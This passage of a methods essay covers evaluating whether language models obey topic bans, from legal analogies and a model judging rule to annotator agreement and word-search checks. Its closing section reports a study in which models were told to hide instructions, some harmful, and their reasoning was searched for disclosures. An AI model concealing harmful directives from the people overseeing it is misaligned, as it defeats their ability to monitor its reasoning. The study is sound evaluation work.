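Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because a text can identify a person without naming them. US health-privacy law and defamation law handle it differently, and a rule for judging whether a model mentioned a forbidden topic can borrow from both.

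Hospitals and insurers in the United States may share patient data freely once it no longer identifies anyone. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (45 CFR 164.514) gives them two ways to meet this standard. They can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and dates more exact than the year, as long as they don't actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis.

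The list of identifiers, like the list of goblins, ends with an open class, which covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. But a characteristic belongs in this class only if it identifies somebody. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". Under the guidance, parts of an identifier also count, so a patient's initials have to be removed as well as the name. A rule for violins can use the same idea to catch "v*olin" and "the V-word".

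The condition about actual knowledge covers whatever the list misses. HHS says that a hospital can't leave "former president of the State University" in a record, because almost any further detail would identify the patient. But a hospital that has merely read studies on identifying people from such data needn't assume that every recipient will use those methods. Judges could follow a similar rule. They should flag a description if they see that it gives the violin away, but they needn't consider whether an exceptionally clever reader could deduce the violin from faint clues such as the weather.

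The expert's route is closer to an inferential rule. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who will receive the data and what else they can look up. In its guidance, HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient data could be riskier in North Carolina. It also shows that details are more identifying in combination. By one estimate, year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code are unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half. A judge should likewise consider the whole answer, since mentions of rosin, a chin and four strings may each be harmless in separate paragraphs but together leave little doubt about the topic.

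Defamation law uses an imagined reader to decide whom a statement is about. To win a libel case, a claimant must show that the statement was about them, even if it didn't name them. In *Dyson Technology Limited v Channel Four Television Corporation* (Dingemans and Warby, 2023), the English Court of Appeal applied the established test of whether the words would reasonably lead people who know the claimant to believe that they referred to the claimant. Channel 4 News had reported on abuse at a Malaysian factory that made Dyson products and had called Dyson an iconic British company. Two of the group's British companies sued, though the broadcast hadn't given either company's full name. The first judge held that the broadcast by itself didn't refer to them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a viewer who knew those companies would take the report to be about them.

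Two of the court's points apply directly to bans. First, a description such as "the Prime Minister" or the man who serves in the shop on a particular corner can identify someone as surely as a name, and a name as common as David Smith may identify nobody. Second, the imagined reader knows some things about the claimant but isn't omniscient and doesn't analyse the text like a lawyer. The appeal judges criticized the first judge's analysis as "unduly refined", and anyone whose job is to look for mentions of violins risks making the same mistake.

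English law deals separately with readers who have special knowledge. In January 2023 the MP Andrew Bridgen compared Covid vaccination to the Holocaust on Twitter. Within hours, the former health secretary Matt Hancock condemned conspiracy theories "spouted by a sitting MP this morning" (BBC, *Libel claim against Matt Hancock can go to trial*). The judge found that "a sitting MP" couldn't identify Bridgen even to people acquainted with him (Campbell, 2025, *Bridgen v Hancock*). Bridgen's libel case depended on readers who knew about other events. A claimant can rely on such readers but has to set out the facts that support the claim (High Court, *Andrew Bridgen v Matt Hancock*). A judge who flags a model's answer because of something only musicians know should also set out the facts that support the flag.

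American jury instructions focus more on how the people who actually received the statement understood it. In the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1704. Defamation per se* (2025), the question is whether they reasonably understood it to be about the plaintiff. In the New Mexico instruction, NMOneSource's *Concerning the plaintiff*, the question is whether they reasonably understood that it was intended to refer to the plaintiff. An optional sentence in the New Mexico instruction allows a statement to qualify even if it applies equally to other unnamed people. On that view, C would still describe a violin although it also fits a viola.

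The comparison with libel is imperfect because a violin has no acquaintances to serve as the readers who might recognize it, so whoever writes the rule has to choose an imagined reader. For an ordinary story, that reader could be an adult who would recognize a violin but has never played one.

### Rulings for the edge cases

If a ban protects a secret, an answer breaks it when the intended reader could work out the topic from that answer. This one ruling covers every edge case. Bans with the other two purposes need a separate ruling for each edge case, and the table proposes a set for the violin ban. The lexical rule here covers "violin" and words with the same stem.

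| Edge case | Example | To stop a habit (lexical) | To spare distress (semantic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "her grandfather's fiddle" | Keeps, unless on the list | Breaks |
| Narrower term | "She unpacked the Guarneri" | Keeps, unless on the list | Breaks |
| Broader term | "She put down her instrument" | Keeps | Keeps |
| Metaphor | "He played the voters like a violin" | Breaks | Breaks |
| Homonym | "a violin plot", a type of statistical chart | Breaks | Keeps |
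| Quotation | A sign that reads "Violin lessons" | Breaks | Breaks |
| Translation | "Geige", the German word | Keeps, unless on the list | Breaks |
| Note about the ban | F | Keeps | Breaks |
| Unavoidable relevance | The user then asks what Paganini played | Not scored | Not scored |
| Conspicuous avoidance | E | Keeps | Keeps |

Narrower terms count as mentions under the semantic rule because a Guarneri violin is a violin. The judge needs to check the context, since the famous Italian workshops also made cellos. Broader terms have to be allowed, or the rule would forbid "instrument", then "object", and eventually "thing".

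Metaphors are harder to classify. Saying that a man played the voters like a violin works by making the reader picture someone playing a violin, which is what a mourner wants to avoid, although a judge could argue that the sentence only concerns politics. "Fit as a fiddle" is different because hardly anyone who says it pictures an instrument. Judges may draw this line differently, so the rule should list the stock phrases it allows.

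With a homonym, the judge should go by the sense and, if the sense remains unclear, rule that the answer didn't mention the topic. HHS takes the same approach to a patient's notes that contain only the words "Newark, NJ". Nobody can tell whether that is the patient's address, a previous clinic or the scene of a car accident, so the hospital may leave it in. Under a lexical rule, which bans the word itself, the sense doesn't matter, because someone who is sick of a word doesn't want to see it in any sense.

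Quotation marks don't change the verdict, because the model chose to put the sign in the story. The exception is text that the user supplied and asked the model to copy. Whether a translated word counts depends in principle on whether the reader understands it, but a judge can't be expected to find out whether the user knows German. It is simpler to count a word for the instrument in any language.

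The note in F could be judged either way. A teacher who is tired of the word in fiction won't mind one use outside the story, but a mourner will wish the model had left it out. The model can confirm that it complied without naming violins by writing "I have followed your instruction", which passes under both rules. If the topic is a secret, even that may reveal too much, because the reader learns that there is something to look for. An operator's ban may need the opposite ruling, as in the airline and weather case.

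Sometimes a later question makes the topic unavoidable. If the user asks which instrument made Paganini famous, the model can't answer without breaking the ban. Marking the answer as a violation penalizes the model for helping, while marking it as compliant credits the model with avoiding a topic it mentioned. Such answers should be left out of the compliance rate and counted separately. This applies only when no good answer could omit the topic. A question about Paganini's childhood might well have a good answer that omits it. A ban that protects a secret also still holds, since the model can decline to answer.

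E counts as obeying the ban because the story contains no violin in any form, and a rule that also banned noticeable omissions would leave the model no safe way to obey.

### A model rule for the violin ban

The rule below is for a user who asked for a story, wrote "Don't mention violins" and gave no reason. It therefore uses the semantic reading, with a limit on descriptions and an exemption for polite notes. Only a trial with real answers can show whether people and LLM judges apply it in the same way.

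1. Read the whole response as an ordinary adult would, once, before looking for violations.
2. Any name for the instrument breaks the ban, in any language or spelling, including "fiddle", "Geige", "v*olin" and the name of a maker when it means a violin.
3. A word for violin players or violin playing breaks the ban.
4. A description breaks the ban if its details, taken together, fit the violin and at most one other instrument.
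5. Quotations, comparisons and denials ("no violin hung on the wall") count like any other text.
6. Broader terms and associated things, such as "instrument", "orchestra" and "rosin", keep the ban unless line 4 applies.
7. Other senses and stock phrases keep the ban, including "violin plot", "on the fiddle" and "fit as a fiddle". So does a word whose sense is unclear in context.
8. A note outside the story that only reports obedience to the ban keeps it, even if the note names violins.
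9. A missing instrument or a lack of music keeps the ban. Record any harm to the story under quality.
10. If the user later asks for something that no answer could provide without mentioning violins, mark the answer "not scored".
11. For every violation, copy out the words responsible and give the number of the line they break.

Under this rule, A and both drafts of B break the ban by name, C breaks it by description, and D, E and F comply with it. If the user is in mourning, the team should delete line 8, which makes F fail. For the creative-writing teacher, the team can replace lines 2 to 7 with a list of words, which lets C and the "fiddle" draft of B pass. For the child's surprise, the team can replace lines 2 to 9 with the single question of whether she could guess what she is getting in the morning.

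## Having people label the answers

Reference labels are the verdicts people reach when they apply the written rule to a sample of answers. A team checks every automatic method against these labels, so errors in them can make a method look better or worse than it is. Labelling also tests the rule. If two careful people apply the violin rule to the same story and disagree, part of the rule may need rewriting.

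### Choosing which answers to label

A random sample of 100 answers would contain too few near-violations to judge a method. Only 60 of the 1,000 answers imagined earlier were near-violations, so the sample would include about six. Searching for forbidden words won't find many more, because neither C nor D contains any.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, had a similar problem with hate speech in Persian tweets. For each year from 2013 to 2022, they picked 500 tweets at random. They then used a trained classifier to estimate the probability that each tweet was hateful, and took 50 more tweets from each tenth of the probability scale. They used these scores only to choose tweets, not to label them. A team studying a ban could do the same with any rough score of how likely an answer is to be a violation. Many near-violations should fall in the middle of the scale. The team would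 still need the random half, because the scorer may give answers like D a very low score.

A sample like this contains too many violations to give the compliance rate directly, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose a rough score divides 1,000 answers into 850 that look innocent and 150 that look suspicious, and people label 100 from each group. They find 2 violations among the innocent-looking answers and 40 among the suspicious ones. Without weighting, the compliance rate is 158 out of 200, or 79%. Scaled up to the full groups, the counts become about 17 and 60 violations, so the estimated compliance rate for all 1,000 answers is about 92%. Labellers found 31% of ParsHate tweets hateful, but for the same reason, that figure doesn't estimate how much of Persian Twitter is hateful.

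### Preparing the labellers

At least two people should label every answer, and they shouldn't discuss their labels until all of them have finished. In *Turkish Delights* (2024), a study of euphemisms, the volunteers could influence one another's labels, so measuring their agreement would have been meaningless. The researchers instead measured agreement on 396 examples labelled by two people who had mostly worked separately.

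Labellers need examples as well as a rule. Line 4 of the violin rule forbids descriptions that fit the violin and at most one other instrument. People will apply it more consistently if they have seen that C and "She raised the instrument to her chin" break it, while "She raised the instrument" doesn't. The chin example breaks it because the only other instrument it fits is the viola. A practice round then shows where labellers still read the rule differently. Bokaei and colleagues used 250 tweets for this, mainly to refine their definitions of implied hate and implied targets. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of coded language in online posts, the labellers practised on 150 items that the researchers kept out of the published dataset. This is sensible because people who have already discussed an answer can't judge it independently.

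The form should also have a "cannot tell" option. The coders in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) could mark a post "unclassifiable" for hate, and "unclear" if they couldn't tell whether its writer agreed with someone. For a ban, "cannot tell" should mean that the labeller lacks information needed to apply the rule, for example because the text breaks off or contains a sentence in Finnish they can't read. Labellers shouldn't use it for close cases, because they would then use it to avoid hard decisions, and the near-violations the team worked to collect would drop out of the labels.

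It is harder to decide whether to tell labellers the forbidden topic, because knowing it helps them notice real hints but can also lead them to imagine hints that aren't there. For example, a story might describe a knight crossing a bridge with a bow on his back and a scroll in his hand. A violin has a bridge and a scroll and is played with a bow, so a labeller who is looking for violins may suspect a deliberate hint, while one who isn't will read it as a story about a knight.

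Whether labellers should know the forbidden topic depends mostly on how "mentioning" is defined. They need to know the topic to apply a lexical or semantic rule, but must not know it if the rule is inferential.

When labellers know the topic, a team can estimate how often they imagine hints of it by adding decoys. These are stories that don't mention violins, written by a model that wasn't told to avoid them. If labellers find hints of violins in 8 of 100 decoys, they are probably imagining hints at about that rate in the other stories that don't mention violins. A team can also add items with obvious errors to check that labellers are paying attention. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) put seven such items in each batch of 53 that they gave to two linguists.

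### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two labellers, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 answers:

| | Ben: violation | Ben: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: violation | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Ana: none | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But both of them pass most answers, so they would often agree even if they ignored the text and handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

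$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Ana flags 18% of answers and Ben flags 17%, so by chance they would both flag $0.18 \times 0.17$, or about 3%, and both pass $0.82 \times 0.83$, or about 68%. Together that gives $p_e = 0.711$, and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.711}{1 - 0.711} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben achieved slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, they both flagged only 10 of the 25 answers that at least one of them flagged.

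Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. If Ana and Ben had both flagged 42 answers, both passed 43 and disagreed on the same 15, their raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. In a real example, linguists working for Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues judged whether remarks plausibly implied what the dataset claimed. They agreed 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.34, which the researchers attributed to the imbalance between the labels. The researchers also reported an adjusted kappa of 0.70. For two labels, the adjustment amounts to fixing chance agreement at one half.

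When people judge what a text is about, similar rates of agreement can come with different kappas. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained labellers decided whether texts were relevant to topics such as age and body weight. They agreed on 90.6% of the texts for age and 89.6% for body weight, but kappa was 0.81 for age and 0.69 for body weight.

A team should therefore publish all four counts from its table along with kappa, so readers can see whether a low kappa reflects confusion or just a shortage of violations. It should also give a margin of error. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for Ana and Ben's kappa is roughly 0.24 to 0.72, using a standard approximation.

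### How far people agree on implied content

People agree less when they have to supply part of the meaning. Three native speakers labelled every tweet in ParsHate under detailed written guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure that works for three or more labellers), was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. When the hate depended on a cultural or historical allusion, agreement fell to 0.43, mainly because the labellers didn't all recognize the same allusions. One tweet asked "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they would prefer. No word in the question is hateful by itself, so a reader has to know that the rope stands for hanging. D depends on the reader's knowledge in the same way.

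Agreement can be much lower when labellers have to interpret a speaker's feelings. In *CEI* (2026), three people judged each of 300 scenarios involving indirect speech such as sarcasm and passive aggression. All three chose the same label in only 43 scenarios, and kappa was 0.21. For deflection, where a speaker dodges the subject, kappa was 0.06, hardly better than chance. Agreement is probably higher for most bans, because whether a story describes a violin is a clearer question than what a speaker feels.

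People can disagree about labels even when the examples were written to fit the categories. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports a study in which 51 people sorted 30 prompts written to fit three categories of implied meaning. On average, two people agreed on a prompt 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.41. Everyone chose the same category for at least one prompt, but for another, only 43% chose the most popular category.

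*CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a study of euphemisms in English, found 72% agreement and a score of 0.415 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It called this score "fair", whereas *Implicature in Interaction* called its almost identical 0.414 "moderate". The number is more useful than these descriptions.

Some researchers have found high agreement on hidden meanings. The two trained labellers in *Beyond Surface Forms* reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained an indirect or coded expression. Their practice round may have helped, and so may the mix of posts. About 45% contained such an expression, and kappa can be low when one label is rare. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), experts on textual inference counted a statement as implied if a reader could reasonably infer it and doing so took a mental step beyond the text. The majority verdict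 matched the dataset's label for 94% of implied statements and 96% of explicit ones. However, this is an easier test than kappa, because a match needed only two of the three labellers.

Practice and precise definitions probably explain part of the gap between these results and the lower ones, but it is hard to know how much because the studies also differ in language, subject and type of label. A team labelling violin stories can reasonably expect better agreement on answers like C than on answers like D, but it has to measure agreement on both.

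### Mistakes or legitimate differences

After measuring agreement, the team needs to choose a label for each answer people disagreed on. Teams usually take a majority vote, then discuss the answers without a majority. Bokaei and colleagues did this, and about 16% of the tweets with implicit hate needed discussion, compared with 6% of those with explicit hate. They assumed each tweet should end up with one label, so they treated agreement as a mark of quality.

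That assumption is sometimes clearly right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes labellers who disagreed about sentences in which the reader supplies a missing action, such as "She began the book". Usually only one label was correct, and people missed it because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Labellers could easily make this mistake with D. Someone who flags it may have forgotten that cellists use rosin too, and would withdraw the flag if reminded.

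Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, argue that some disagreements between raters aren't mistakes. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five existing datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate, on a slider, how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

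If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster. But for 20% of them, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters tended to predict the held-back ratings better. In one case, people were divided over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Asking more people wouldn't settle that, because both groups would grow.

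Giving people more context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a follow-up experiment, the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw two words to 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. If the pattern holds for stories, labellers who read the whole response, as the violin rule requires, may disagree more than labellers who see one suspicious sentence. They should still read all of it, because clues can add up.

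These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave their labellers different tasks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted to know what people naturally infer, while Bokaei and colleagues wanted people to apply a definition. A team with a written rule is also asking people to apply a definition, and it can settle some disputes by writing the answer into the rule, as in "at most one other instrument".

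But a rule can't settle everything. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction lacks the context to show what the speaker wants, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. "Don't mention violins" is ambiguous until the team decides whether it bans the word or the instrument. "Describes a violin" is vague, and even if the rule limits how many other instruments a description can fit, people will disagree about which ones a given phrase fits.

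Deleting the answers that labellers disagree on is a poor solution when checking whether a model broke a ban. *Turkish Delights* removed examples on which the labellers split two against two. That makes a cleaner dataset of euphemisms, but a team that did the same with a ban would discard near-violations.

### Letting labellers accept both labels

When the labelling criteria have several valid interpretations, a labeller may find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling forms are forced-choice, meaning that people must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every label they find reasonable, which gives a "response set".

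Imagine two groups of ten people who label D under a rule against giving the topic away:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "violation" | 1 | 2 |
| Accept only "no violation" | 4 | 8 |
| Accept both | 5 | 0 |
| Pick "violation" when forced to choose | 2 | 2 |
| Find "violation" acceptable | 6 | 2 |

In Group 1, four of the five people who accept both labels pick "no violation" when they have to choose, perhaps because they would rather not accuse the model. On a forced-choice form, both groups cast two votes for "violation" and eight for "no violation". But most of Group 1 thinks it reasonable to call D a violation, while most of Group 2 doesn't.

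An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices do not in general determine the response sets, even if the labellers never make mistakes. The exception is a form with options that cover every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell labellers to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. This is different from "cannot tell", because a labeller who chooses "maybe" understands the model's answer.

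The extra option matters most when a team uses the labels to choose an LLM judge. For example, the people and the LLM might both accept either label for D, but when forced to choose, the people usually pick "no violation" and the LLM usually picks "violation". The LLM will then appear to be wrong about D even though it agrees with the people. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that such tie-breaking often harmed the choice of judge more than careless labelling did. In the final version of the paper, they tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. The standard method, which relies on forced choices, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

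With response sets, the team must also decide how many labellers must find "violation" acceptable before an answer counts as one. With a threshold of one half, D is a violation under Group 1's labels but not under Group 2's. No statistic can determine the threshold, but a team can report how much its results depend on it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) does this for scam tweets, on which the average agreement between labellers was only 0.25. It repeats one analysis with three definitions of a scam, ranging from a tweet that one labeller flagged to a tweet that all three flagged. Ana and Ben's labels give a compliance rate of 75% if one flag is enough for a violation and 90% if two are needed.

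Someone who treats disagreement as noise will give C and D one label each. Under the violin rule, C is a violation and D is not. A labeller who decides otherwise has made a mistake, which the vote or discussion corrects.

Whether an answer can have two reasonable labels depends on which ban the labellers were applying. If they saw only "Don't mention violins", both labels are reasonable for C, because the user may object only to the word. Once the team has adopted the semantic rule, the only reasonable label is "violation" for C and "no violation" for D. The team can therefore settle disagreements about this ban by vote or discussion, but it should keep the original labels in case the rule changes.

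D is different if the ban protects a secret. Suppose three of ten readers who don't know the topic think of a violin and seven don't. A majority vote would give "no violation" and hide the fact that three in ten readers would have known. Discussion wouldn't help, because the three would explain rosin to the seven, and then all ten would know. The team should instead record the share of readers who thought of a violin. If the secret is one child's present, the readers should know about as much about orchestras as she does.

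## Searching for the words

Once people have labelled a sample, a team can test automatic checks against their labels. The simplest check is a program that searches each answer for forbidden words. It suits a ban on a word, but teams also use it for bans on a topic, which requires a wider search to catch answers that name the topic in other ways. A wider search catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

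### From one word to a list of synonyms

The program should first normalise the text, which means removing differences in typing that don't affect the meaning. It changes capitals to lowercase so that "VIOLIN" matches "violin", deletes invisible characters and rejoins words split across two lines. But capitals sometimes do affect the meaning. Once "Apple" has become "apple", a search for mentions of the company will also match a recipe for apple pie. Normalising also doesn't undo deliberate disguises such as "v*olin", so the team needs a separate pattern for those, such as one that accepts any character in place of the first "i".

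Next, the program should match whole words. Otherwise a search for "viola" would also find "violation", and a search for "cello" would find "cellophane". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which examines why models use a word after an instruction not to, counts a match only if no letter or digit comes directly before or after the word. Under this test, "violin's" matches "violin", but "violins" and "violinist" don't.

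Forbidden phrases also have to stay whole. *Don't Say It!*, the study of models playing Taboo, describes a filter that split them up. One Italian card forbids "per la miseria", a common interjection, and the filter treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. As a result, it blocked 2,171 words and pieces of words, including "larghezza" ("width").

To catch other forms of a word, the program can compare stems. A stemmer cuts endings off words by fixed rules. The rules in Snowball's *The English (Porter2) stemming algorithm*, for example, remove the "s" from "violins", so F's note now matches "violin". They don't remove a plain "-ist", so "violinist" still doesn't match, but they do shorten "-ogist", so a ban on "geology" would also catch "geologist". The older stemmer in Snowball's *The Lovins stemming algorithm* does remove "-ist". A team that wants to count "violinist"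 as a form of "violin", as Taboo players do, should therefore check its stemmer or add the word to the list.

Stemmers can also merge barely related words. Before version 3.0.0, Snowball's English stemmer merged "organ" with "organic", so a filter for mentions of organs could have flagged a sentence about organic carrots. The rules also contain an exception for the surname "Howe", because a search for Sir Geoffrey Howe during a demonstration at the House of Commons showed that the stemmer merged his surname with "how".

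According to Stanford NLP, a research group, stemming "increases recall while harming precision". Recall is the share of real violations that a search finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The group's example is an older English stemmer that reduces "operate", "operating", "operation" and "operational" to "oper". Under a ban on surgical operations, this stemmer would flag "operating system". A lemmatizer, which looks for a word's dictionary form, would keep "operation" and "operating" separate. But it wouldn't match "violinist" to "violin", because "violinist" has its own dictionary entry.

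The last step is to add synonyms. With stemming, "fiddle" matches both "on the fiddle" and "he fiddled with the radio". The team can also list things associated with violins. The table compares each search with the labels under the violin rule, which makes A, both drafts of B, and C violations.

| Search | Flags | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole word "violin" | A | B (both drafts), C | None |
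| The same, with the English stemmer | A, F | B (both drafts), C | F |
| Adding "violinist" | A, B ("violinist"), F | B ("fiddle"), C | F |
| Adding "fiddle" | A, B (both drafts), F | C | F |
| Adding "bow", "string", "chin" and "rosin" | A, B (both drafts), C, D, F | None | D, F |

The program can easily avoid the false alarm on F if it can separate the story from the note and search only the story. The search in the last row has a bigger problem. It has perfect recall on these examples, but in ordinary fiction it would flag gift bows, bowing actors and any mention of a chin. Requiring three of the associated words in one sentence would help, since C has "bow", "strings" and "chin" while D has only "rosin". But the program would then flag "The archer bent his bow until the string touched his chin" and miss a real violation, "She raised the instrument to her chin".

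### Taboo in Italian

*Don't Say It!* shows how much difference stems make in practice, because it counts exact words and related forms separately. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Each card has forbidden words and a target word for the other players to guess. Two small models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, described each target in at most 30 words. A program then compared the stems and dictionary forms of the words in each description with those of the words on the card.

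| Model and method | Exact forbidden word | Related form only | Target word used | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no ban | 52.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma, ban in the prompt | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma, words blocked in advance | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma, words blocked while writing | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemma, internal features steered | 31.4% | 11.9% | 1.0% | 55.7% |
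| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, ban in the prompt | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, ban in the prompt | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 72.2% |

The no-ban row shows that about a third of Gemma's descriptions would have counted as compliant by luck. With the ban in the prompt, a search for exact words would have put Gemma's compliance at 97.4%. Counting related forms as violations lowers it to 92.8%, and also counting uses of the target word lowers it to 91.2%. Related forms made a larger difference for people. When annotators gave spontaneous, speech-like clues, 97.4% of the 39 clues passed the exact-word search, but only 82.1% passed once related forms counted, which is six more failures. This is probably because people who are talking quickly don't check whether their words share a root with a banned one.

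Reasoning, the working a model writes before its answer, helped gpt-oss-20b a great deal. According to the paper's text, the reasoning version's remaining violations were all related forms, but the results table lists exact words on 1.0% of cards (two cards) and related forms alone on 0.5% (one card). On two cards, the model also used up its allowance for reasoning without producing a description. The two exact matches could have come from the program searching the unfinished reasoning instead.

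The researchers also tried to enforce the ban by blocking words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One method set the probability of any token resembling a forbidden stem to zero before the model began. The other checked the stem of each finished word and, if it matched a forbidden one, went back and made the model choose again. Under both methods, Gemma's only failures were descriptions that used the target word. The prompt included no rule against using that word, although using it ruins the clue. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word on 17.5% of cards under both methods, compared with 12.9% with no ban.

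Steering changed the model's internal activity instead. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that responded to it most strongly. They then pushed Gemma away from those features as it wrote, without telling it which words to avoid. The paper gives compliance as both 55.7% and 56.7%. The figures in its table suggest that 56.7% is the share of descriptions with no forbidden words or related forms, and 55.7% is the share left after also excluding the 1.0% that used the target.

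Even the lower figure may be too high, because a search for Italian words will usually miss their English translations. About 45% of the steered descriptions that annotators read slipped into another language, most often English, French or Spanish.

### Clues that obey the rules and give the word away

In the game Taboo, players try to make everybody think of a target word without saying it or the other words forbidden on the card. If the target were "violin", C would be an excellent clue, provided that the card didn't also forbid "bow" and "strings". A perfect player always makes everybody think of a violin and never says "violin", so a word search would give that player a compliance rate of 100%.

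The eight annotators came close to this. They wrote 40 clues after taking time to think, and 97.5% of these used no forbidden word or related form. The other annotators guessed the target from 85% of these clues, compared with 95% of the spontaneous ones. The researchers suggest that spontaneous clues did better because the speaker could refine them as the guesser responded.

The models' clues were much less successful, with people guessing only 31% of the targets. They guessed 23% when the ban was in the prompt, 31% with steering and 38% with blocked words. The researchers think that a model told to avoid words becomes vague, while blocking makes it find a more precise paraphrase. That is plausible, but the percentages imply only 64, 29 and 63 descriptions in the three conditions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

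Some descriptions avoided the card's forbidden words by describing the wrong thing. Given "semolino", which means semolina, the steered Gemma described a small, hard bump on the skin, often caused by irritation. A word search can't distinguish this from a good clue, since neither contains a forbidden word.

The researchers also had the two models guess the target from each description without seeing the card. They checked whether the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely next tokens. When Gemma read its own descriptions, this happened for 24.7% of those written without a ban and 11.3% of those written with the ban in the prompt. The rate was about 17% for descriptions written with words blocked and 21.1% for those written with steering. With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, the rate was below 10% for all four sets.

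Neither model ranked the target first for any clue written by a person, but this does not show that the descriptions kept the target secret, because people guessed most of the clues they tried. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring, because a model that would have begun its guess with "The word is" gets no credit for the word that follows. A team that uses guessers to test for inferential mentions should let them finish their guesses.

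### One-word answers

A word search is more convincing when the model's answer is too short to contain a description. Rana gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with one expected answer each, such as "The capital of France is ___". The prompt asked for exactly one English word and forbade the expected one. The ban covers the word "Paris" but not the city, since Rana suggests "the city on the Seine" as a reasonable way to avoid the word. The one-word limit excludes that phrase and leaves little room for near-violations like C.

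Rana wanted to know whether a ban fails more often when the forbidden word is the natural answer. The measure is $P_0$, the model's probability of answering with that word when there is no ban. Rana took 16 answers to each question under the ban and fitted a curve to the resulting 40,000 verdicts:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

The curve rises from about 5% when the model would almost never have used the word to about 45% when it would almost always have used it. The actual rates were 5% for questions with $P_0$ below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana fixed several errors and reran all the experiments.

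The choice of questions therefore has a large effect on the compliance rate. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each question, it used the forbidden word on 624 of the 2,500, or 25%. Rana had deliberately spread the questions across different levels of $P_0$, and a set containing only questions with obvious answers would have produced a much higher figure. Some questions also leave the model no correct way to comply. One asks for the chemical symbol for gold, and the only right answer is the forbidden "Au". A team could count such questions separately, as the violin rule does when a user asks what Paganini played.

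### Explicit and implicit references

Some bans cover a kind of remark, which no list of single words can describe. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave eight models hidden instructions, some harmless and some harmful, and told them never to use phrases such as "based on my instructions". They then searched the models' written reasoning with regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow alternatives and gaps. One pattern matches "the prompt" followed by "says", "tells", "wants", "instructs", "asks" or "requires".

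The researchers sorted the patterns into three groups. Sixteen patterns match direct references to instructions, nine match references to the ban itself, such as "forbidden phrases", and the rest match "implicit" references. The main result counts a match in either of the first two groups as a disclosure. Implicit references were recorded but left out. By that count, the model Qwen3-14B disclosed harmful instructions in 43.4% of its reasoning texts and harmless ones in 29.5%.

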